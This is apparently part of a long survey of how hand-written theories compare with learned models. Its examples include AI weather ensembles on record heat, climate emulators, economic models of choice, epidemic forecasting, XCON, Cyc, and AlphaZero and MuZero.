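| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

The second score was also biased. It can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss, which favours models that predict averages. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might want misses penalised more heavily instead. The models differed much less in how well they could distinguish likely records from unlikely ones.

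### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

With an ensemble, forecasters don't have to choose between the average and one possible outcome. In the example, about ten of 50 forecasts should give 41°C, which amounts to a 20% chance of a record. The Brier score rates such forecasts by the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Forecasting 20% every day scores 0.16, compared with 0.20 for never forecasting a record and 0.80 for always forecasting one.

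ECMWF's physics-based ensemble already works this way, as do newer AI models, including Google's GenCast and its successor, FGN. Three studies from October 2026 compared them on extreme weather: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues), *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues).

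| Study | Events | AI ensembles against the IFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Wessel and colleagues | Heat records on land, 2022 | Both better at every range up to five days |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Heat, cold and wind records on land, 2022 | All four better on heat and cold, three of four on wind |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | 178 tropical cyclones, 2021–2023 and 2025 | Better on location, but peak winds too weak |

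For heat records three days ahead, FGN's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN. A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the IFS ensemble's share of such misses to 9–16% and improved its Brier score by 14%, but the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

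Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at records that fell by a wide margin, where Zhang's AI models had been weakest. The AI ensembles' lead over the IFS on heat records grew with the margin, partly because the IFS predicted too many such records. For heat two standard deviations beyond the old record, the IFS forecast about eight times as many cases as occurred. Only 28 occurred, so this is weak evidence about the greatest extremes. Even for ordinary heat records, about 99% of FGN's advantage two days ahead came from cases where no record fell, so it mostly reflects avoiding false alarms, which is useful but a different skill from predicting a disaster.

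FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's location than the IFS ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that Chalumeau and colleagues could score. Both FGN and GenCast made the strongest winds too weak. ECMWF's forecasts had less of this problem, and the AI models' winds were close to those in ERA5, so the fault may come from their training data. The AI models' storms did have a realistic relationship between wind and pressure, with stronger winds at lower pressures.

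The choice of reference data can also change the results. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analyses that ECMWF uses to start its forecasts, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles they tested had been trained on those analyses and scored clearly better when the analyses were the reference, but the results were mixed when ERA5 was. When checked against weather station measurements, which are more independent, the AI ensembles again scored better, by 7–19% on the Brier score.

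Zhang and colleagues had mostly tested the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analyses. When Van Velthoven and colleagues tested all the deterministic forecasts for 2020 against ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records, but HRES was better when they used ECMWF's analyses. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference, so the original criticism is best supported for wind.

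These findings are consistent with Sun's experiment. A heat record in London may be ordinary weather in Madrid, so a network's global training data may include similar conditions. The October studies tested such local records and did not withhold similar events from training. AI ensembles can therefore be better at forecasting most record heat and still fail on a storm unlike any in their training data.

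### Climate projection

Forecasters can check a weather model against thousands of outcomes a year, but no one can yet check a projection of the climate in 2100. Comparing models with today's climate isn't enough to show which is right, because models that fit it equally well can respond differently to warming, as the two snowmelt laws did in the river model. Physics gives good reasons to expect more carbon dioxide to trap heat. The response of clouds is much less certain, and it is the largest source of uncertainty about how strongly the climate will amplify the warming. Climate models depend on tuned approximations to represent clouds.

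Climate models are also slow, so researchers train emulators, fast models that imitate a climate model's output. Some are neural networks meant to generate thousands of years of weather with little computation, so scientists can estimate how often the rarest events occur. Sun and colleagues warn that these estimates may be unreliable for storms stronger than any in the training data.

Other emulators predict how temperature and rainfall will change under a given path of emissions. The traditional method, pattern scaling, assumes that each place changes in proportion to the global average:

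local change = a × global warming

If a place in the Arctic warms 2.5 times as much as the global average, then 2°C of global warming means 5°C there. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Björn Lütjens and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this linear method on ClimateBench, a standard set of emulation tasks on which neural networks held the best scores. The linear method scored better than ClimaX, a network with about 100 million parameters, on three of four variables, including temperature and rainfall.

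The result for rainfall was surprising because rainfall doesn't respond to warming as simply as temperature does. The explanation was noise in ClimateBench, which had only three simulations for each emissions path. Even the average of the three contained a lot of natural variation from year to year and decade to decade. The networks partly fitted this chance variation, while a straight line was too rigid to fit it.

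Lütjens and colleagues then averaged 50 simulations, which reduced the noise by a factor of about four. Pattern scaling was still better for temperature, but a neural network could now beat it for rainfall. This is the same trade-off as in the crossover formula. In both versions of the test, the correct answers came from a climate model, so an emulator with a perfect score would also reproduce that model's mistakes about clouds.

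## Theories of human behaviour tested against learned predictors

Weather models combine undisputed laws with approximations that modellers have to tune. Human behaviour has no such laws, only theories with a few equations and some adjustable constants. But economists and psychologists, unlike river and weather forecasters, can find out how accurate the best possible prediction would be by asking many people the same question.

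### How complete a theory is

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, score a theory by

completeness = (naive error − theory's error)/(naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error is that of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The best achievable error is the error that remains even when a predictor makes perfect use of the available information. A theory that does no better than the crude rule scores 0, and a theory that captures every predictable pattern scores 1, even if people's answers vary so much that its predictions are often wrong.

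In their main example, 179 students in Zurich each valued the same 50 lotteries by stating the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each one. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. For a chance p of winning z and otherwise nothing, it predicts a payment y that satisfies

y^α = w(p) × z^α, with w(p) = δp^γ/(δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The fitted constants were α = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. For a 10% chance of winning 100, w is 0.23 and the predicted payment is 16, although the lottery pays 10 on average. For a 90% chance, the predicted payment is 67, although the average is 90. With these constants, the theory predicts that people overvalue unlikely wins and undervalue nearly certain ones.

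The naive prediction that people value each lottery at its average payout had a mean squared error of 103.81, and prospect theory's error was 68.43. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts the average of other people's answers to the same lottery. Its error was 65.58. Prospect theory therefore achieved 35.38/38.23, or about 92%, of the possible reduction in error, a share called its completeness. The table's error is still 63% of the naive error, because people value the same lottery differently. Variation this large is one reason for a safety proof to treat people as nondeterministic.

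These figures also provide the missing value in the crossover formula. The theory's structural error, b², is about 68.43 − 65.58 = 2.85, and the noise variance is about 65.58. The theory has 4 constants and the table has 50 entries, so the table should become more accurate than the theory after roughly 65.58 × 46/2.85, or 1,060 answers, which is about 21 per lottery. This estimate is rough because the standard errors of the two error estimates are larger than the difference between them. The table also makes no predictions for lotteries outside the 50 it covers.

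Fudenberg and colleagues tested the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model on people's first move in a new game. The model assumes that some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the simpler types. Each error below is the share of moves predicted wrongly.

| Games | Random guess | Theory | Best achievable | Completeness |
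|---|---|---|---|---|
| No move is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Cooperation would pay far more than the theory's moves | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| One move is clearly the best reply to random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

The theory is almost complete where its simplest assumption determines the answer, but elsewhere it misses about a third of the predictable pattern. A theory of how people imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, was only 14% complete. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025) reports that a neural network trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games predicted choices better than the leading theories.

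A flexible enough formula can fit almost anything, so a high score doesn't establish that a theory is true. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which measures how much conceivable behaviour the theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead penalises a theory for the whole range of predictions it allows, not just its best-fitting one.

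The score also depends on the questions asked and the information supplied. Recording each student's age or earlier answers might allow better predictions, which would make the same theory less complete. Outside the laboratory, the same situation rarely recurs often enough for a lookup table, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out. Researchers can use a flexible learning algorithm as the benchmark instead, but any pattern the algorithm misses will make the theory look more complete than it is.

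### Relaxing a theory one assumption at a time

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They then trained a series of neural networks with fewer and fewer assumptions built in. The most restricted kept the form of expected utility theory,

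value of a gamble = Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ

where xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ its probability, but learned the function u from data. The next also learned how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted took in both gambles and could combine the numbers in any way.

| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and probability weights | 82.3% |
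| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which both classical theories rule out. Peterson and colleagues used this finding to write a model called the mixture of theories, which has two payoff functions and two probability weighting functions. Small networks take both gambles as input and set how the two functions of each kind are blended. The model predicted choices on new problems about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data, so most of the classical structure could stay once the false assumption that each gamble is valued independently was removed.

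The ranking depended on the amount of data. With as few problems as in earlier experiments, cumulative prospect theory beat the older, looser version of prospect theory, but with more problems the order reversed. This experiment comes closer than most to isolating how much each assumption reduces accuracy, because the networks share the same data and much of the same design.

However, these results may not carry over to people other than Peterson's online participants. Other researchers found that networks trained on these participants' choices predicted laboratory data much less accurately than new online problems. The online participants chose more nearly at random, even when one gamble was plainly better. Adding guessing and other decision noise to a network trained on laboratory data explained more than half of the discrepancy. The problems where Peterson's unrestricted network most improved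 on the classical theories included some with a plainly better gamble, so the network may have partly learned the participants' inattention.

### A theory as an input to a learning algorithm

BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools) is a theory of choice that assumes people combine a gamble's average payoff with the results of a few imagined draws, and try to avoid choices they are likely to regret. In 2018 its developers and others held a contest to predict choices between gambles, including choices made after people had seen the results of earlier ones. Teams fitted their models to 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 more that the organisers kept secret. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the outcome.

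The winning entry used gradient boosting, an algorithm that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs included BEAST's predictions and 13 hand-written features based on BEAST's assumptions. The score in the table is the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does.

| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of people |
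|---|---|---|
| BEAST with gradient boosting | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry with theory only | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only entry with no behavioural theory | 16 of 20 | 15.2 |

The gap between the first two was not statistically significant, so with 210 problems the learning algorithm added little to a good theory. Removing either BEAST's predictions or the hand-written features from the winner made it less accurate. The choice of theory also mattered. On gambles with stated odds and no feedback, a learning algorithm scored 16.8 when given BEAST's predictions and 7.6 when given the best version of prospect theory instead.

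In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that the hybrid, now named BEAST-GB, predicted better than neural networks trained on extensive data, and that it also predicted well in experimental settings it had not been fitted to. Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST alone fell behind their best network as the number of problems grew, so a theory can be a valuable input even when it is too inaccurate to use alone.

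This success is weaker evidence that BEAST describes how people think. The 2019 paper notes that an algorithm based on decision trees would do just as well if all of BEAST's predictions were reversed, so that 80% became 20%. The theory helps the algorithm by separating problems that lead to different choices. As with the absurdly arranged river model, the accuracy of a hybrid does not show that its handwritten part is correct.

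### From one group of people to another

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested theories and learning algorithms on new groups of people, using lottery valuations from 44 groups in 14 published papers. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two learning algorithms, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a kernel regression.

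When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested each model on the same group, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's. They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, dividing its error by the lowest error any model achieved when fitted to the second group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest could do as well as prospect theory on a new group but sometimes did much worse.

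The algorithms' disadvantage came mainly from new lotteries rather than new people. Andrews and colleagues looked at 30 groups from different countries that had valued almost the same 27 lotteries, and found that the theories and the algorithms transferred about equally well. If the algorithms had mainly learned quirks of particular groups, they should have transferred worse here too.

A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only training observation is that people value an even chance of 10 or nothing at 3. Both a decision tree and expected utility theory can fit this perfectly. If another group values the same lottery at 4, both are wrong by 1. For a lottery with a 10% chance of 20 and a 90% chance of 10, which people value at 11, the tree still predicts 3 because that is the only value in its training data, while the theory predicts just under 11. The theory's formula connects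 the two lotteries, as the correct law connected old and new conditions in Ge's theorem, but it doesn't help when people respond differently to the same lottery.

The random forest's worst cases fit this account. Three groups had valued lotteries that all offered the same two prizes with different probabilities. The random forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of these groups and 1.4 times after training on any other, according to a simple rule fitted to the results. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap. So theory's advantage outside the training data depends partly on how narrow those data are, and a learned model trained on broad enough data might not have the same weakness.

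### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt at such breadth. It is one of Meta's Llama language models, trained further on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. The final paper, published in 2025, also tested it on familiar tasks with a new story or a changed structure, and on kinds of task missing from its training. It did well on these too, and more consistently than smaller models and the original Llama.

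Much of the criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system thinks as people do. These are strong objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they don't count against its forecasts, which are what a world model needs.

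Namazova and colleagues raised a more practical objection in 2025. In the usual test, Centaur receives a participant's real choices so far and predicts only the next one. When they instead had it generate whole sequences, continuing from its own choices, its behaviour departed systematically from people's. The water tanks showed the same difference between predicting the next reading and predicting a long run of readings.

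### A weight on economic theory

Researchers can also build a theory into a learning algorithm by training it on data the theory generates. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes a network trained first on many choices generated by BEAST, then adjusted using far fewer human choices. Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide had introduced a similar idea in macroeconomics in 2004, using a single number, λ, to control how much weight the theory gets.

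Their method combines two kinds of model. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives the course of the economy from assumptions about how households and firms plan ahead, how slowly prices change and how the central bank sets interest rates. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each economic series from recent values of all the series, with no theory about why they move together. A VAR with seven series and four quarters of history has 203 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 30 years of quarterly data.

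In a DSGE-VAR, the economist in effect adds artificial observations from the theory to the real ones and fits the VAR to both. If there are 120 real quarters and λ is 0.5, the theory contributes the equivalent of 60. With λ at zero, only the real data count, and as λ grows without limit, the VAR must behave as the theory requires. In the simplest case, each coefficient is a weighted average:

coefficient = (λ × theory's value + estimate from data)/(1 + λ)

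Let b be the error in the theory's value and v the variance of the estimate from data. The expected squared error is then (λ²b² + v)/(1 + λ)², which is smallest when

λ = v/b²

If b² and v are both 0.04, the best λ is 1 and the combined error is 0.02, half the error of either source alone. With four times as much data, v falls to 0.01 and the best λ to 0.25. This is the same crossover formula, except that the modeller can now combine theory and data in any proportion.

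Economists can plot the model's fit against λ. They usually measure fit by the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data after averaging over its possible coefficients. This equals the product of the probabilities the model would have given to each new quarter in turn, so it falls if the model is too flexible or too rigid. The 2004 study used a small theory of US output growth, inflation and interest rates, and the fit peaked at a λ somewhat below one. In 2007, Del Negro and Schorfheide repeated this with Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, using a much larger theory and seven series. The fit again rose and then fell, peaking at around one, where theory and data have about equal weight.

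Models with an intermediate λ also generally forecast better than the unrestricted VAR, and better overall than versions held strictly to the theory. But in the 2004 study they only roughly matched a VAR with the "Minnesota prior", a statistical rule of thumb that starts by assuming each series will stay near its last value. Economic theory may therefore help partly by restraining an overly flexible model, which a rule with very little economics can also do.

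DSGE-VAR comes closest to plotting accuracy directly against the amount of written structure. But the peak applies only to one theory, one statistical alternative and a limited record, and by the formula above it should move towards the data as the record grows. A single λ also loosens all the theory's assumptions together, so varying it can't show which of them is wrong.

The method also provides little evidence about how a theory will perform under new policies, which are the main reason economists want such theories. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships measured under an old policy may fail under a new one. A theory of how people plan could in principle predict the change, but a good fit under past policies doesn't show that it will. Past accuracy can also mislead when economic conditions change. After the 2008 financial crisis,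 Del Negro and colleagues found that a DSGE model with financial frictions, such as higher borrowing costs for firms in trouble, forecast better in periods of financial distress, while a version without them did better in calm periods. An economist who chose between the models by their accuracy in calm years would have left out financial frictions, which mattered in the crisis.

### Epidemics and the people in them

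In epidemic forecasting challenges, teams submit predictions from written and learned models by the same deadline, before the outcome is known, so they can't choose a model with hindsight. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run influenza forecasting challenges since 2013, and a similar hub began collecting COVID-19 forecasts in 2020.

The mechanistic entries mostly divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. If S of N people are susceptible, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day, and a fraction γ recovers daily, then the number infected, I, follows

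dI/dt = (βS/N − γ)I

Statistical models instead extrapolate from recent counts and past seasons. In a 2019 study, Nicholas Reich and colleagues compared 22 models over seven US influenza seasons, using only data that would have been available when each forecast was made. The best statistical models did as well as the best mechanistic ones or slightly better, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. Influenza suits both kinds of model because it returns every winter and people usually react to it in much the same way.

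COVID-19 forecasters had no past seasons to learn from, and people's behaviour changed within weeks. Suppose nearly everyone is susceptible, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.2. Infections grow by about 10% a day and reach 16 times their starting level in four weeks. If people cut their contacts by a third, β falls to 0.2 and infections stop growing. The equation is right in both cases, but a forecaster who doesn't foresee the change in β will overestimate infections by a factor of 16. The equation can't predict whether people will reduce their contacts because of rising deaths or the forecast itself, or whether governments will close or reopen schools.

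Leaving out the mechanism didn't solve the problem. In early April 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle fitted a curve to deaths, assuming that they would fall after the peak much as they had in places hit earlier. It projected about 60,000 US deaths by early August, but over 150,000 people had died by then. One of the more accurate models in the COVID-19 hub, from the University of Massachusetts, kept the equations for infection but let β drift over time and estimated it from the latest deaths. This resembles the river hybrids, in which a network reset the parameters every day. Such a model can follow a change in behaviour soon after it happens but can't predict the next one.

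In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated the hub's forecasts of deaths. A combination of all the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. AI-written programs later beat this type of combined forecast for hospital admissions. Mechanistic and statistical models both did well individually. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead, and forecasts of cases tended to fail when a wave was about to turn. These contests test whole forecasting systems fairly, but they are a poor test of written structure because the teams also differed in skill, data and how often they revised their models by hand.

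Mechanistic models remain useful for predicting the effects of interventions. A modeller who supplies the effect of a vaccine can use a model's equations to estimate what would happen if vaccination were twice as fast, which extrapolating recent cases can't directly show. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams for projections under stated assumptions about vaccines, restrictions and variants. According to a 2023 evaluation, the projections stayed valid for 22 weeks on average before an unanticipated variant made the assumptions obsolete.

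## Expert systems, Cyc and game rules

Epidemic forecasting contests at least give hand-written and learned models the same task. XCON and Cyc, two of the best-known attempts to write down knowledge by hand, were never compared with learned models in this way. Their histories can show what was possible and how the labour was spent, but not what would have happened if people had written less. Board games allow a cleaner comparison, because people can write the rules exactly, and DeepMind built one program that planned with those rules and another that had to learn its own model.

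### XCON and the computers it configured

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". In the 1970s Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose almost every part of a computer, so most orders were unique. Staff had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and plan how everything would fit together. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), three attempts to automate this work had failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began a fourth, first called R1 and later XCON.

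XCON was a world model only in the loose sense that its rules amounted to predictions about which parts would work together once assembled. DEC had designed most of this world, which should have made it easy to describe, but McDermott (1980), in *R1*, counted over 3,300 facts about 420 components, plus 480 rules for combining them, many of which nobody had written down before. For example, a nine-slot backplane (a rack of sockets for circuit boards) could usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the second and third in a box, because those two drew power from different regulators and all the boards in one backplane had to use the same regulator.

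The first version of McDermott's configuration program had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that the experts could supply much of this knowledge only after they saw the program make a mistake. For two parts of the job, they swore they had told him everything relevant when they had not.

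In a formal test in late 1979, XCON made 12 mistakes on 50 orders, nearly all in details finer than those human configurers worked out. People at DEC expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. But between May and December 1980, factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports were spread fairly evenly over five causes, two of which were faulty input and confusion by the person reporting. XCON's own rules or parts list were therefore at fault in roughly a quarter of orders. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of what customers could ask for.

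XCON improved a great deal, and sources usually put its later accuracy at 95–98%. Bobrow and colleagues report a figure of over 97%, but this is the share of orders for VAX-11 computers that XCON configured, not the share it got right. A common estimate of the savings is $25 million a year, and a course text from the University of Auckland repeats DEC's own claim of about $40 million. Nobody can know what DEC would have spent without XCON, but even the lower estimate would easily have covered the cost of the 50 or so person-years of development.

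Polit, who worked at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that keeping any expert system up to date is probably its largest cost. The number of rules in XCON kept growing, and Soloway (1987) reports in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed every year.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
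| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway |

At XCON's 1987 size, changing half the rules each year meant about 3,100 changes, or 12 every working day. Much of this work dealt with new products and tasks rather than mistakes in the original rules. Bobrow and colleagues classify some 2,500 rules that DEC added after the first version. Nearly half corrected or refined what XCON already did, about 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables. The crossover formula treats the structural error b² as a constant, but XCON's would have grown with every new product unless DEC kept paying to update the rules. A learned model would have had the same problem, perhaps a worse one, since an engineer can write a rule for a new part before anyone has ordered it.

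The rules also became harder to change. In 1980 McDermott thought that extending such a system was "quite easy", because each rule carried its own conditions. At first he was right, and programmers added two unplanned abilities with almost no changes to the existing rules. By 1987 the developers were struggling. Neumann (1988) explains in *Configuration Expert Systems* that they had used various tricks over the years to make rules run in the right order. Some rules also served several situations, so a person changing one could not be sure of its original purpose.

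Part of the trouble was the rule format. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies* illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, between 1 and 10, where x must be larger than y. A constraint states this directly as x > y. A rule might read "if x = 10, then y = 9", which covers one case and picks one of nine permitted answers. The rule therefore mixes a fact about the product with a decision about how to search. Later configurators keep the two separate. Siemens has relied on constraint-based configurators for over 25 years, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Successful Application of Constraint Technologies at Siemens* (Falkner, Friedrich and colleagues, 2017).

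Hand-written product knowledge therefore outlasted the expert systems boom of the 1980s. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, says the boom ended because the systems were brittle, could not learn, and were expensive to build and maintain, but adds that databases and other ordinary software absorbed many of the techniques. The collapse is also poor evidence against mechanistic models, because many expert systems contained no mechanism. MYCIN, a medical system, linked symptoms to diseases without modeling how a disease produces its symptoms.

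### Cyc and common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to fix this brittleness. He often pointed out that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car had measles, because nobody had entered the fact that cars don't catch diseases. Lenat wanted to write down the knowledge that encyclopedia writers take for granted, for instance that people stay dead once they die and that a glass of water spills when overturned. He expected Cyc to learn most of the rest by reading once it contained enough of this knowledge.

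| Date | Size | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat's estimate in the mid-1980s | 250,000 rules | 350 person-years |
| 1995 | About 1 million assertions | About 100 person-years |
| 2017 | About 24.5 million assertions | Over 1,000 person-years |
| Yuxi Liu's estimate, 2025 | About 30 million assertions | About 2,000 person-years |

An assertion can be a general rule or a single fact, so these counts only roughly measure how much knowledge Cyc contained. Still, they suggest that the work never got much easier. By 1995, the project had produced an average of about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Over the whole project, the average was about 15,000, although Lenat had expected Cyc to take over most of the work.

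At first, Cyc's developers tried to keep the whole knowledge base consistent. Consistency matters in logic because anyone who accepts both a statement and its opposite can prove anything. But ordinary knowledge is full of apparent contradictions. Vampires don't exist, yet Dracula is a vampire. A table is solid to someone laying out plates and mostly empty space to a physicist. Around 1990 the developers gave up on global consistency and divided Cyc into contexts called microtheories. Each must be internally consistent but can contradict the others. This works well when somebody knows which context a question belongs to. But choosing the context takes common sense, so the division moved some of the difficulty to that choice.

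Cyc had paying users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to turn medical researchers' questions into database searches. Other projects included a database on terrorism and a program for teaching mathematics. In a 2003 pilot study called Project Halo, Lenat's company Cycorp and two other teams each encoded 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus by hand. All three systems answered new exam questions about as well as the median student. The encoding cost roughly $10,000 a page, or $10 million for a 1,000-page textbook. Hand-written knowledge could evidently support reasoning about new questions in a narrow field, but it was too expensive for most fields.

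Lenat never accepted that Cyc had failed. In a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published a month before Lenat's death, he argued that language models needed explicit knowledge and step-by-step reasoning like Cyc's, and proposed combining the two approaches. Marcus later wrote that Lenat had chosen the right problem but had not fully succeeded, and that others would need a different path. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos had called Cyc a catastrophic failure. In a long 2025 history of the project, Liu concluded that it had never reached intellectual maturity and probably never would.

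The critics are right that Cyc fell short of Lenat's own standard, which was that it should come to learn mainly by reading. It is harder to establish why. Marcus and Ernest Davis complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, so there is no curve of accuracy against the number of rules. Its developers may have written too few rules, written the wrong ones, or chosen an unsuitable logic. The best evidence against the project is that language models picked up a great deal of common sense from text, which undermines Lenat's premise that people would have to write most of it down first.

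### A rule's exceptions

Cyc also had to deal with the qualification problem, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, named in the 1970s. However many exceptions to a rule people list, someone can think of another. In McCarthy's example, a person can use a boat to cross a river unless the boat leaks, the oars are missing or broken, the boat is chained to the bank, or the river is frozen.

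One remedy is to replace the list with a default:

has a boat, and nothing is abnormal → can cross

A program using this rule assumes that nothing is abnormal until it is told otherwise, and withdraws its conclusion if someone reports a leak. People seem to reason in a similar way. But the rule no longer guarantees a correct prediction, since the boat may have a leak that nobody has noticed. A sound overapproximation would have to allow both crossing and not crossing, so it would not help someone decide whether to get into the boat.

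Adding exceptions one at a time can also improve accuracy very little. If 1,000 possible exceptions each spoil one crossing in 100,000, together they spoil about 1% of crossings. An expert who writes down 100 of them lowers the error rate only to 0.9%. Writing down exceptions reduces errors much faster when a few of them account for most failures, as with the limits on space and power in DEC's cabinets.

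### AlphaZero and MuZero

The list of exceptions does end if people made the world themselves and have stopped changing it. In chess, a king that has moved can't castle, and every such exception is in the rule book. A program can therefore contain a perfect model of the board.

DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaZero (2017) the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games and no advice on strategy. The rules served as an exact simulator in which AlphaZero could try moves and search ahead, while a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning from each position. The network learned from games that the program played against itself, including 44 million games of chess.

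MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, does not use the rules when it looks ahead. It learns three functions:

s₀ = h(positions so far)

(r, sₖ₊₁) = g(sₖ, move)

(p, v) = f(sₖ)

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns the game so far into a list of numbers, s₀. The second predicts how a move will change those numbers and what immediate reward, r, will follow. The third suggests the next moves, p, and estimates the final result, v. Training compares only the predicted rewards, moves and results with what happened in real games. The numbers in s don't have to record where the pieces are, and nothing forces the imagined moves to be legal.

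MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go, with a somewhat smaller network. In Go, its learned model still worked well when DeepMind ran searches about 100 times as long as those in training. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, where AlphaZero could not compete because it had no simulator to search with.

A perfect written model gave no advantage in playing strength once the learned model had enough practice. With millions of games, a flexible model's estimation error can become too small to matter. MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, but the two programs also differed in their networks and training, so this doesn't show that MuZero's learned model was better than the exact rules.

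MuZero's success still depended on the rules. It planned without using them, but its practice games ran in an ordinary program that enforced them and supplied the legal moves for the current position. Rivers and economies don't provide the millions of fresh, perfectly recorded trials that such a program can.

Playing well is also weak evidence that a program's model is accurate. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's model was unreliable at predicting the results of strategies unlike those MuZero had practised. An exact simulator doesn't have this problem. When DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied nine variants of chess in 2020, including one without castling, they could change the rules in AlphaZero's simulator and know that the new model was right. They still had to retrain the network to play well. Language models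 can now write such simulators from a game's rules, which makes exact models even easier to build.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general lesson from histories like these in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a system helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later, progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes the system. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

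Sutton's argument is strongest as a claim about change over time. Hand-written knowledge improves only as fast as people can write it, whereas computing power has grown exponentially for decades, so a comparison at today's scale will tend to overrate the hand-written system. Built-in knowledge can also make a method more complicated and less able to use extra computing power. Sutton also thinks people can't write out the contents of minds, which he calls "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that they should build in methods for discovering that complexity, such as search and learning, and leave out what they have discovered themselves. Cyc fits this account closely, and AlphaFold 3's simpler geometry also fits it.

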